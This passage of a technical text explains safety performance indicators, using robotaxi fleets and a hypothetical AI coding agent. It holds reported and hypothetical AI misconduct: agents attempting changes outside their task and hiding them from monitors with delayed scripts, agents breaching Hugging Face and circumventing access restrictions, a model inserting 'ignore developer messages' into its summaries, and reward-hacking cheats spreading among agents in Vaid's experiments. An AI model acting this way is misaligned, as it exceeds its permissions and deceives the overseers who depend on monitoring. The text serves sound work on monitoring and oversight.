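| Instructions: the agent does not try to change anything else | Sessions with an attempt, successful or not | At most 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 sessions a week |
| Detection: the monitor notices attempts | Planted attempts that it flags | At least 95 per cent | 400 planted attempts a month |
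| Halting: flagged sessions stop in time | Flagged planted attempts halted within 10 seconds | At least 99 per cent | About 380 flagged attempts a month |

Each sub-claim has a likely defeater. An engineer may give the agent wider access to get past an error message and forget to withdraw it. The agent may look for another route when a command is blocked. It may write a script that makes the change an hour later, so that the command the monitor checks looks harmless. The company may install a monitor that flags more attempts but takes 11 seconds to do so, which would satisfy the detection SPI but violate the halting one.

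Together, the thresholds must be strict enough to meet the top claim. The company detects and halts 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent, of attempts, so about 6 per cent get through. If wide access and attempts are independent, the rate of changes outside the task is 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 0.06, or 0.6 per million sessions, which is within the limit of 1.

Wide access and attempts to make changes outside the task may well not be independent. Engineers probably grant wide access for long, vague tasks, in which the agent is also more likely to stray. In the worst case, all 20 attempts allowed each week happen in sessions with wide access, and the agent makes about 60 changes a year outside its tasks while all four SPIs are satisfied. The company needs a fifth SPI limiting sessions with both wide access and an attempt to 1 in 100,000. That allows about ten such sessions a year, which is enough to notice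 a large increase.

The SPIs also affect one another, because the company uses the monitor to count attempts. Suppose the agent makes 30 attempts a week, over the limit of 20, and the monitor now detects only half of them. The company counts 15 and concludes that the agent is following its instructions. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the count by the detection rate, if the planted attempts resemble the real ones.

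All the figures assume that the monitor sees everything the agent does, and the delayed script would violate that assumption. Once a day, the company could compare the change history of its files with the monitor's log and count any change it cannot trace to a person or a logged command as a violation.

The engineers reject three other candidates. The number of alerts from the monitor would fall to zero if someone switched the monitor off. The percentage of the agent's work that engineers accept measures product quality and is not tied to any claim here. Deletions of customer databases are far too rare for a count of them to be useful.

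Suppose the company adopts a new, more persistent model, and attempts rise from 12 to 60 a week. The permissions block nearly all of them and the company halts the rest, so the agent still changes nothing outside its tasks. The top-level count stays at zero, but the instructions SPI is in violation within a week.

### Key risk indicators for frontier AI

Frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI use a different pair of indicators. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define a key risk indicator (KRI) as a measurable proxy for the level of risk, most often a model's score on a test of dangerous skills. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. Developers set a rule that if a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the KCI threshold. If they cannot, development has to stop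 until they can.

The thresholds depend on the developer's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. In Campos and colleagues' fictional example, the tolerance is a 1 per cent chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. If a model solves 60 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must secure it to a specified level. Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, a model of the risk determines the third.

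Suppose that in tests before release, a new model for the coding agent attempts changes outside its task in 3 sessions per 1,000, three times the old limit. To keep the expected rate at 0.6 per million, the company can let through only 2 per cent of attempts instead of 6. If 99 per cent of detected attempts are still halted, the monitor has to detect 99 per cent of attempts instead of 95. The attempt rate in tests is the KRI, and the detection rate is the KCI.

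When a model crosses a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold, it has become more capable or more inclined to do harm, and the developer needs stronger safeguards. The crossing does not show that any claim is false. A safety performance indicator (SPI) violation is closer to a key control indicator (KCI) falling short after the model has crossed the KRI threshold, because the claim that the safeguards are sufficient is then false. Developers also measure many KRIs before release, whereas SPIs are mostly measured during operation.

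The difference is smaller after release. Campos and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring both indicators, and suggest counting the interactions per month in which users get around a model's safeguards. They also suggest setting some KRI thresholds on real incidents, such as cyberattacks carried out with the model, in case the original risk estimate was too optimistic. With a threshold and a link to a claim, either count would be an SPI. They concede that the relationship between a model's skills and real damage is still hard to quantify. A company can check the arithmetic for its coding agent against thousands of sessions a week, but nobody has comparable data on $500 million cyberattacks.

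Companies' published frameworks were still far from this ideal at the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. This study and Campos and colleagues' framework both come from SaferAI, which was in effect grading companies against its own proposal. It also graded only what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Even so, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and many described their thresholds in unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Without a defined tolerance, an outsider cannot work out how strong a company's safeguards need to be.

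## Collecting the data from a running system

An indicator with a sensible threshold is still misleading if the events it should count go missing on the way. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to know how often its cars pass within half a metre of a pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. The cars cannot keep everything their sensors produce, so each one saves a short clip only when something triggers a recording, such as an object close to the car. The car uploads the clip, a reviewer decides whether it shows a real close pass, and an analyst links it to a software version. In one invented month, the cars make 40 such passes while the computer is driving:

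| Step | Passes left | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The pass happens | 40 | |
| The car saves a clip | 35 | It never detected five of the pedestrians |
| The clip reaches the company | 33 | Two cars had full storage |
| A reviewer confirms it | 30 | The reviewer took three for false alarms |
| An analyst links it to a software version | 28 | Two clips had no version number |

Each step loses at most an eighth of the passes that reach it, but together the steps lose 30 per cent. The first loss is the most serious, because the five missing passes are the ones in which the car did not detect anyone.

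The company then divides 28 by the 2 million kilometres on the odometers and reports 14 passes per million kilometres. But human drivers drove 400,000 of those kilometres, and the computer drove the other 1.6 million. The computer's true rate is 25 passes per million kilometres. With a threshold of 20, the company would think the SPI was satisfied when it was violated.

### Automated vehicles

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) designed a process like this for Britain's Department for Transport, as a proposal for a national monitoring scheme rather than a set of legal requirements. They distinguish a measure, which is a single observation such as one collision, from an SPI, which is calculated from many observations by removing false positives, sorting the rest by driving conditions and dividing by exposure.

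In this scheme, the vehicle's operator collects the data and the manufacturer is responsible for it. The manufacturer also sorts the data and calculates the SPIs. The regulator gathers figures on human driving and compares the SPIs with them. This division of work is practical because the manufacturer understands its own data best, but it means the company being assessed carries out most of the steps at which events can be lost from the data.

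Triggers produce many false alarms. Perren and colleagues point out that a proximity trigger cannot distinguish a car hitting a pedestrian from a pedestrian brushing past the car. A car that crosses a road marking may be letting an ambulance through. Somebody has to investigate each event, establish its severity and record the circumstances before counting it. A company could save work by making its triggers stricter, but it would then miss an unknown number of real events.

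Vehicle records can also miss severe crashes, because a collision may destroy the recorder or the sensor that should have triggered it. This skews the data towards minor events. Perren and colleagues therefore want the scheme to draw on police reports, insurance reports, collision investigations and roadside equipment as well as the vehicles' own records. A second source also provides a rough check on how complete the first is. If the police know of 20 collisions and the cars recorded 17 of them, the cars' records are about 85 per cent complete for the kind of collision that police hear about. This check is of little use for minor bumps, because few people report them.

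Missed pedestrians are harder to count, because the car and the police may both fail to notice them. Perren and colleagues consider two approaches. The first is to search the car's own data for signs that it corrected itself, such as a change in how it classified an object. This can reveal pedestrians the car recognised late. The second is to use a separate monitoring system that does not depend on the driving software. The company needs this system to find pedestrians the car never recognised.

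Every record should include the software version, since an average over two versions can hide a fault in one of them. But manufacturers may update their cars so often that too few collisions happen between updates to compare versions, which is another reason to collect leading indicators. Even the 28 close passes in the invented month would leave only seven per version if the fleet were split evenly among four versions.

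Distance is only a rough measure of exposure, because some kilometres are more dangerous than others. Suppose a fleet makes 4 close passes per million kilometres on main roads and 24 in town. If it drives equally on both, its overall rate is 14. If the company expands its town service until three-quarters of the driving is there, the rate rises to 19, although the cars drive no differently on either kind of road. Perren and colleagues recommend dividing the data by the conditions that affect risk and possibly setting different targets for each. However, each division leaves fewer events in each group.

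### OpenAI's review of its own agents

AI agents leave a more complete record than cars do, since a company can log every command and every piece of text. The difficulty is reading it all. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system in layers for finding unauthorised behaviour by agents inside the company:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it works.
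- Layer 1 is a reviewer that is itself an AI model.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation, after which people respond.

A probe is a useful first screen because it takes so little compute that it can run on everything. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports finding an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a reward. Its probes detect that signal in real time. A probe trained on one kind of misbehaviour may well miss another, though, so a company that screens with probes also needs a way to find what they miss.

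A company can look for incidents its monitors miss by reviewing a random sample of the activity that no layer flagged. It can also test the monitors on events it already knows about, as OpenAI does with recorded incidents. Suppose a company runs 100 recorded incidents through its monitors, which flag 80 as urgent and another 10 for routine review. All 90 count as detected, but a person might not see the 10 sent for routine review in time to intervene.

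A high detection rate is also easier to achieve on recorded incidents than in daily use. An incident is recorded only if somebody notices it, so the test set probably contains too few of the incidents that are hard to notice. OpenAI also tests the system with simulated attacks and audits its current internal traffic. Of these tests, only the audit can show how many real events the monitor is missing now.

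Losses accumulate across layers as they do across the steps in a car company. If four layers each pass on 95 per cent of the real events they receive, people see only 81 per cent of them. The first layer's detection rate therefore overstates how many events reach a person, and companies should measure that number directly. The same problem arises in ordinary security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial alerts before human analysts see them. If one of these systems wrongly dismisses an alert, the mistake stays hidden unless somebody also samples the dismissed alerts.

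People can report events that no monitor flagged. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure under which any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI has also used models to look for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, including cases that the users did not recognise. But users can only react to what they see, so this method would do little to reveal a change to a file that nobody has opened.

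Reviewers also need a rule for what counts as one event. In one incident that Fried and Sabin report, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, so the count could be 1 or 27. Either is defensible, but if a company switches between them, its count will rise or fall even when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

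The software version recorded for an agent should cover its standing instructions as well as the model. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that after one agent kept trying to get around an access restriction, OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them. If the log had named only the model, the improvement would have had no apparent cause. The monitor's version should also be recorded, because a better monitor finds more events and can make the agent look worse.

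Choosing a unit of exposure is also difficult, because sessions differ in length. Suppose a new model works for 200 steps per session where the old one worked for 50. If unauthorised attempts per session double, the rate per step has still halved. Which rate to use depends on the claim in the safety case. If it limits attempts per session, the company has to count sessions, but the rate per step would help its engineers find out what changed.

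### Estimating what the monitor missed

The hypothetical coding agent described earlier runs 20,000 sessions a week, and its safety case allows at most 1 session in 1,000 to include an attempt to change something outside the task. Over 16 weeks it runs 320,000 sessions. Reviewers confirm such attempts in 300 of the sessions the monitor flagged. They also read a random 5 per cent of the unflagged sessions, about 16,000, and find attempts in 4 more.

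Each unflagged session had a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled, so the 4 that reviewers found represent about 4/0.05 = 80. Adding the 300 that the monitor detected gives an estimated total of 380, so the monitor's estimated detection rate is 300/380, or 79 per cent.

This changes whether the SPI is violated. The 300 confirmed sessions come to 0.94 per 1,000, which is within the limit, but the estimate from the random sample is 1.19 per 1,000, which is above it. Suppose the monitor also flagged 95 per cent of the attempts that engineers planted to test it. Dividing 300 by 0.95 gives 316 sessions, or 0.99 per 1,000, still just within the limit. The planted attempts would then apparently have been easier to spot than the real ones. Random sampling avoids that problem because it uses real sessions.

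The estimate is imprecise because 4 is a small count, and another sample might have contained 2 or 7. Under the Poisson distribution, which is usually used for rare events, a count of 4 is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a true average between about 1.1 and 10.2. Multiplying by 20 gives between 22 and 205 missed sessions, so the detection rate could be from roughly 59 to 93 per cent. Even if the sample had contained no missed sessions, the monitor could still have missed some. If it had missed 58, there would be a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁸) that none was in the sample.

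A larger sample narrows the range. If reviewers read 20 per cent of the unflagged sessions, four times as many as before, and found 16 attempts, the estimate would still be 79 per cent, but the range would shrink to about 70 to 87 per cent.

An improvement that takes less work is to sample suspicious sessions more heavily. Suppose the monitor scores every session, and reviewers read half of the 16,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and 1 in 38 of the remaining 304,000. They still read 16,000 sessions in total. In the estimate, each event found in the first group counts as 2 and each event found in the second counts as 38. If 70 of the 80 missed events are in the first group, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 39 events to 21. If the scores are uninformative, this method does worse than a simple random sample, because most of the missed events will be in the group where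 reviewers read only 1 in 38 sessions.

These estimates assume that the reviewers are right. Each mistake in the 5 per cent sample changes the estimate of missed events by 20. If one of the four events was harmless, the estimate drops to 60 and the detection rate rises to 83 per cent. If the reviewers overlooked a fifth, the estimate rises to 100 and the rate falls to 75 per cent.

Reviewers probably miss more attempts in the sample than in flagged sessions, because a flag shows them where to look. Suppose they recognise every attempt in the flagged sessions but only half of those in the sample. The sample then contained 8 attempts, the monitor missed about 160, and its true detection rate was 65 per cent. Reviewers can also easily mistake harmless sessions for attempts, since nearly all the sampled sessions are harmless. Mislabelling 1 in 16,000 adds about 20 nonexistent attempts to the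 estimate.

The company has to measure this bias, because reading more sessions does not remove it. For example, it can have two people review some sessions independently and mix sessions with known attempts into the sample. Reviewers should not know which sessions the monitor flagged. An AI reviewer should differ from the monitor as much as possible, because similar models may miss the same events.

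### Coverage, delay and privacy

A sample of unflagged sessions can only include logged sessions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore treats coverage and detection as separate claims for outside evaluators to test. If the coding agent's monitor covers 90 per cent of sessions and detects 79 per cent of the events in them, it detects 71 per cent of all events (0.90 × 0.79), assuming that events are equally common in the sessions it does not cover.

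Companies can find it hard to measure how much of their own systems' traffic they monitor. OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic was outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Rein, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Kaufman spent three weeks examining the system as it stood in July, partly to estimate the monitored share for themselves (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). METR estimated that 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, according to Cross (2026) in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*. For agents that used the company's stronger models through another interface, the estimate was only about 75 to 94 per cent. OpenAI's and METR's figures may describe different traffic at different times, but the difference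 between METR's own estimates shows that a single coverage figure can mislead.

An operator can find gaps in monitoring by comparing the monitor's log with a record kept for another purpose. If a company bills its departments for computing, for example, any billed use missing from the log went unmonitored. A car company can compare its logged mileage with odometer readings. Until the operator closes a gap, it should divide events by the monitored exposure alone and state how much exposure went unmonitored. Unmonitored custom setups may also be riskier than ordinary ones, in which case the monitored rate will be too low for the system as a whole.

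An event that is still in progress needs a response within minutes. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to CPO Magazine, the new rules call for a human investigator to pick up highly concerning activity within 30 minutes and examine it within another 30. If the investigator cannot establish in that time that it was a false alarm, the process must be shut down. A slow review therefore stops the agent's work, which seems right when the possible harm is large.

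Delay also distorts the indicator. If reviewers take weeks to confirm events, the latest month can look safer than earlier months even when it wasn't. A company can correct for this by counting each event in the month it happened and tracking how long confirmation takes. If reviewers usually confirm 60 per cent of a month's events by the end of that month, 12 confirmed events at that point suggest a final total of about 20.

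Privacy limits what a company can keep and who can look at it. Clips from a car show faces, number plates and where passengers live, while an AI agent's sessions may contain private messages or customer records. The company can calculate the metric inside the car and send only the count, but then reviewers cannot remove false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to upload short clips, blur faces, let only trained reviewers see them, and delete most of them after review. The company should keep a small random sample for longer, with tighter access, so that it can recount old events when it changes a definition. Some customers of an AI company may refuse to let anyone read their sessions. The company should count those sessions as unreviewed exposure, because treating them as free of events would artificially lower the reported rate.

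## Setting thresholds when losses are rare

Suppose an automated-vehicle company accepts at most one serious incident per 100 million kilometres, and its fleet has one in its first 50 million. That is twice the accepted rate, but the company can't conclude that the fleet's true rate is above the limit, because a fleet that exactly met the limit would often have an incident this early.

### From a budget to a count

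If incidents are independent and happen at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k incidents as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number. Here λ is 0.5 for 50 million kilometres, so a fleet that exactly meets the budget has a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident over that distance, a 9 per cent chance of at least two and a 1.4 per cent chance of at least three. One incident is therefore weak evidence that the fleet exceeds the budget, two justify a closer look, and three are hard to attribute to chance.

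The threshold depends on how far the fleet has driven. This table gives the smallest count that a fleet exactly on budget would reach less than 2 per cent of the time:

| Distance driven (km) | Incidents expected | Threshold | Rate at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 2 | 20 times the budget |
| 50 million | 0.5 | 3 | 6 times |
| 100 million | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| 500 million | 5 | 11 | 2.2 times |
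| 1 billion | 10 | 18 | 1.8 times |

Early on, only a very dangerous fleet is likely to cross the threshold. The chance of three or more incidents in 50 million kilometres is 88 per cent for a fleet with ten times the budgeted rate, but only 19 per cent for a fleet with three times the budgeted rate.

### What a clean record proves

If the true rate is r, the chance of covering n kilometres without an incident is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n units of exposure with no events, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. Covering 50 million kilometres without an incident shows only that the rate is below about 6 per 100 million kilometres. The company needs about 300 million kilometres without an incident to show that it meets its budget.

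*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes this calculation for deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur, and the same fleet would need 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers on injuries.

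On an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year estimate silly, because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a developer could prove a car safe before it was allowed on the roads in large numbers. Collecting the evidence with Jones's fleet would expose the public to the risk.

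A larger problem is that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience, a point Koopman (2025) makes in the same exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If a fleet drives 5 million kilometres a week and receives an update every week, a clean record for one version shows only that its rate is below 60 per 100 million kilometres. Koopman adds that the human death rate varies with many factors, so companies can choose a comparison rate that makes them look good.

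Strigini agrees that it is normally wrong to assume the car doesn't change, but still finds the calculation useful. It gives the most that a driving record could prove under ideal conditions, and many claims exceed even that limit.

### Using what engineers knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only distance as evidence. Engineers usually know more, for example that a simple backup system they have checked thoroughly can stop the car. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) include such knowledge using a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

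Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any road tests, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would also need a probability for every possible death rate. With few or no deaths in the data, the result depends heavily on those probabilities, which nobody can justify. The conservative method considers every way of assigning them consistent with the engineers' 90 per cent confidence, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested.

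If the claim is that the car is as safe as a human driver, then in the worst case the remaining 10 per cent probability is on a car only just more dangerous than a human driver. That car is the hardest to expose by driving it. It would complete 69 million miles without a death 47 per cent of the time, while the safer car would do so about 99 per cent of the time. After 69 million miles without a death, the engineers' doubt falls from 10 per cent to 0.10 × 0.47 / (0.10 × 0.47 + 0.90 × 0.99), or 5 per cent. They need only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Engineers who start with 10 per cent confidence instead of 90 need 476 million miles to reduce their doubt to 5 per cent.

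A death makes the claim much harder to support. Suppose the engineers who have 90 per cent confidence want to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. By the same formula, they need about 190 million miles without a death, but if one death occurs, they need 3.9 billion miles in total. After a death, the worst case is that the safe version of the car would almost never cause one, because the death then almost certainly came from the dangerous version.

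The method can also handle an update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. If they are 99 per cent confident, it needs 19 million clean miles, and if they are 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the engineers are now relying on a weak belief about how the versions compare, instead of 90 per cent confidence in a specific target.

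The method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineers' original target, however far the car drives. The result also depends heavily on the initial 90 per cent confidence, which developers have an incentive to set high.

### Alarm limits from past data

When a company has no budget derived from a claim, it can compare an indicator with its own history. Airlines do this by setting limits at one, two and three standard deviations above the indicator's previous average. The rules in *Safety Performance Measurement* trigger an alarm when one value exceeds the third limit, two in a row exceed the second, or three in a row exceed the first.

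ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) acknowledges that an erratic history produces lenient limits. In ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 average 3 and give a third limit of 4.5. Rates of 1, 5, 1 and 5 also average 3, but they vary four times as much and give a third limit of 9. A slow deterioration can also escape notice if each year's higher average becomes the baseline for the next. Under guidance from TCAA, Tanzania's civil aviation authority, operators reset the limits every one or two years.

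These limits work poorly for rare events. A normally distributed quantity exceeds the third limit by chance about once in 740 observations. For the fleet with 0.5 expected incidents, the standard deviation is √0.5, or 0.71, and the third limit is 2.6, so three incidents set off the alarm. The chance of three or more incidents is 1.4 per cent, about ten times the chance of exceeding the limit under a normal distribution. ICAO advises that such limits work best with ample data and for purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines.

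### Adding up small signs

A cumulative-sum test can detect a moderate rise sooner, because it combines evidence from many events. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases for a Poisson Process*, describes a version for rare events that uses the gaps between them. After each event, the analyst calculates

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + k − X_i)

where X_i is the exposure since the previous event, and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Gaps shorter than k raise the sum and longer gaps lower it, but never below zero, so a long good spell cannot hide a later deterioration.

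Take the robotaxi company that allows 20 close passes of pedestrians per million kilometres, or one every 50,000 kilometres on average. To detect a doubling of this rate, Bourke's calculations give k = 0.755 and h = 3.50, measured in average gaps, with the sum starting at half of h. Here is an invented run of six close passes:

| Close pass | Distance since the last one | In average gaps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
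| Start | | | 1.75 |
| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.3 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 30,000 km | 0.6 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 5,000 km | 0.1 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 45,000 km | 0.9 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 10,000 km | 0.2 | 3.43 |
| 6 | 10,000 km | 0.2 | 3.98 |

The sixth pass sets off the alarm, although none of the gaps is remarkable by itself.

With these settings, a fleet that stays at the acceptable rate has a false alarm about once every 100 events, or 5 million kilometres. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after about eight events, or 200,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives 1.6 million kilometres a month would therefore have a false alarm about every three months and detect a doubling in about four days. A higher h would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. Smaller increases take longer to detect. In another of Bourke's examples, the test takes about 11 events to detect a 50% increase, even with false alarms twice as frequent,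 at one every 50 events.

A similar test works for quantities that engineers measure at regular intervals, such as braking distance. Each measurement adds to the sum the amount by which it exceeds its normal average, minus k (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that with k at half a standard deviation and the alarm threshold h at five standard deviations, false alarms come once in 465 observations on average. Such a test usually detects a rise of one standard deviation within about 10 observations, while a rule that waits for a single value above three standard deviations takes about 44.

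Neither version of the test helps much with the losses themselves. At a budget of one death per 100 million kilometres, the test would need about eight deaths over nearly 400 million kilometres to detect a doubled rate. The test is more useful for the frequent events lower in the safety case.

### Watching a hundred indicators

Each indicator adds false alarms. A chart with limits three standard deviations above and below the average produces an average of one false alarm per 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. A company that checks 100 independent indicators every month should therefore expect about three false alarms a year.

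Monitoring many indicators makes it harder to set thresholds for rare events. If each of 100 indicators has a 1.4 per cent chance of a false alarm in every period, the chance of at least one is 77 per cent. To bring that below 5 per cent, each indicator's chance must fall to about 0.05 per cent. The fleet that expects 0.5 incidents per period would need to raise its threshold from three incidents to five. A fleet with ten times the budgeted rate would then cross the threshold 56 per cent of the time, down from 88 per cent.

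The company could instead keep the threshold at three, do a quick check at the first crossing, and investigate fully if the same indicator crosses again in the next period. By chance alone, one of the 100 indicators would cross twice in a row about once in 50 periods. This approach delays the full investigation by one period, which is acceptable for worn brake pads but not for a fault that could kill someone next week. Transport Canada advises in its *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* that a limit should not be so high that a major increase produces no alert, or so low that ordinary scatter produces too many.

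### When one event is enough

For some claims, the right threshold is a single event. The simplest case is a limit so strict that the company expects almost no events. If the limit is one incident per 10 billion kilometres, a fleet that meets it has only a 0.5 per cent chance of an incident in 50 million kilometres, so an incident within that distance is strong evidence that the claim is false.

The company has to choose the period in advance, because it affects how strongly a single change counts against the agent. The safety case for the hypothetical coding agent allows one change outside its task per million sessions. If the agent is exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one such change is 2 per cent in a week of 20,000 sessions and 63 per cent in a year of a million. A company that raises an alarm after any week with such a change should expect about one false alarm a year from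 an agent at the limit, and it may well accept that if the change could be a deleted customer database.

One event is also enough when it reveals a specific defect. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* mentions robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. Every car in a fleet usually runs the same software, so if one car fails to recognise a stopped school bus, the others probably will too. The company doesn't need to estimate a failure rate to know that the claim "the car stops for school buses" is false. Koopman argues that a good average does not excuse such patterns, especially when the risk falls on children or other vulnerable people.

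### Incidents that spread

The Poisson distribution assumes that one incident does not make another more likely. This assumption can be badly wrong for AI agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested it in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

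In the main model Vaid tested, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still copied it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Among the rest, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12 per cent when they did.

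Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks happen in ordinary use. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even so, the experiments that changed only what agents could see are good evidence that one violation can cause others.

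Clustering makes false alarms more common. Suppose a fleet or a group of agents still averages 0.5 incidents per period, but incidents always come in threes. Clusters then occur once every six periods on average. The chance of at least three incidents in a period equals the chance of at least one cluster, which is 15 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent if incidents were independent.

When incidents come in clusters of three, a clean record is also weaker evidence of a low incident rate. The rule of three then limits the rate of clusters to 3/n, and therefore the rate of incidents to 9/n. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles would become 825 million.

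Larger counts have the same problem. The coding agent's safety case allows 20 attempts a week to make changes outside the task. If attempts are independent, an agent averaging 20 a week has about a 0.3 per cent chance of making 34 or more in a given week. If they come in groups of five, the chance is 11 per cent. A company can check for clustering by comparing the variance of its weekly counts with their average. The two are about equal when events are independent, and the variance is five times the average when events come in groups of five.

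One remedy is to count each outbreak as one event when testing the rate, and to track outbreak size with a separate SPI. Without the second SPI, a cheat copied by 50 agents would count the same as a single cheat.

### Forecasting behaviour that has not yet appeared

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to answer millions. If none of the thousand produces a dangerous answer, the developer can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to producing a dangerous answer.

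A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance, p, the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. According to extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, these scores should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

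For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a 1 in 163,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 3,000 chance. The values of −log p are 12 and 8, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two-thirds. Extending this trend gives a forecast of about 1 in 200 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 35 for 100,000, so the developer could anticipate the risk without having seen a harmful answer.

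Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

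The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Its average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do.

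Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in real time after release. If it were given a threshold and tied to a claim, it would be an SPI that could be violated before the first harmful answer. It would be most useful for behaviour so dangerous that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

The forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study the effect of users changing their approach or putting the model to new uses, and their largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day. In Vaid's experiments, a change of setting raised the cheating rate from 7 per cent among agents tested alone to 94 per cent among agents who had seen a teammate get away with cheating. A developer who tested only solitary agents would not have predicted the higher rate, even by extrapolating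 to a million more of them.

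## Measuring how close an event came to a loss

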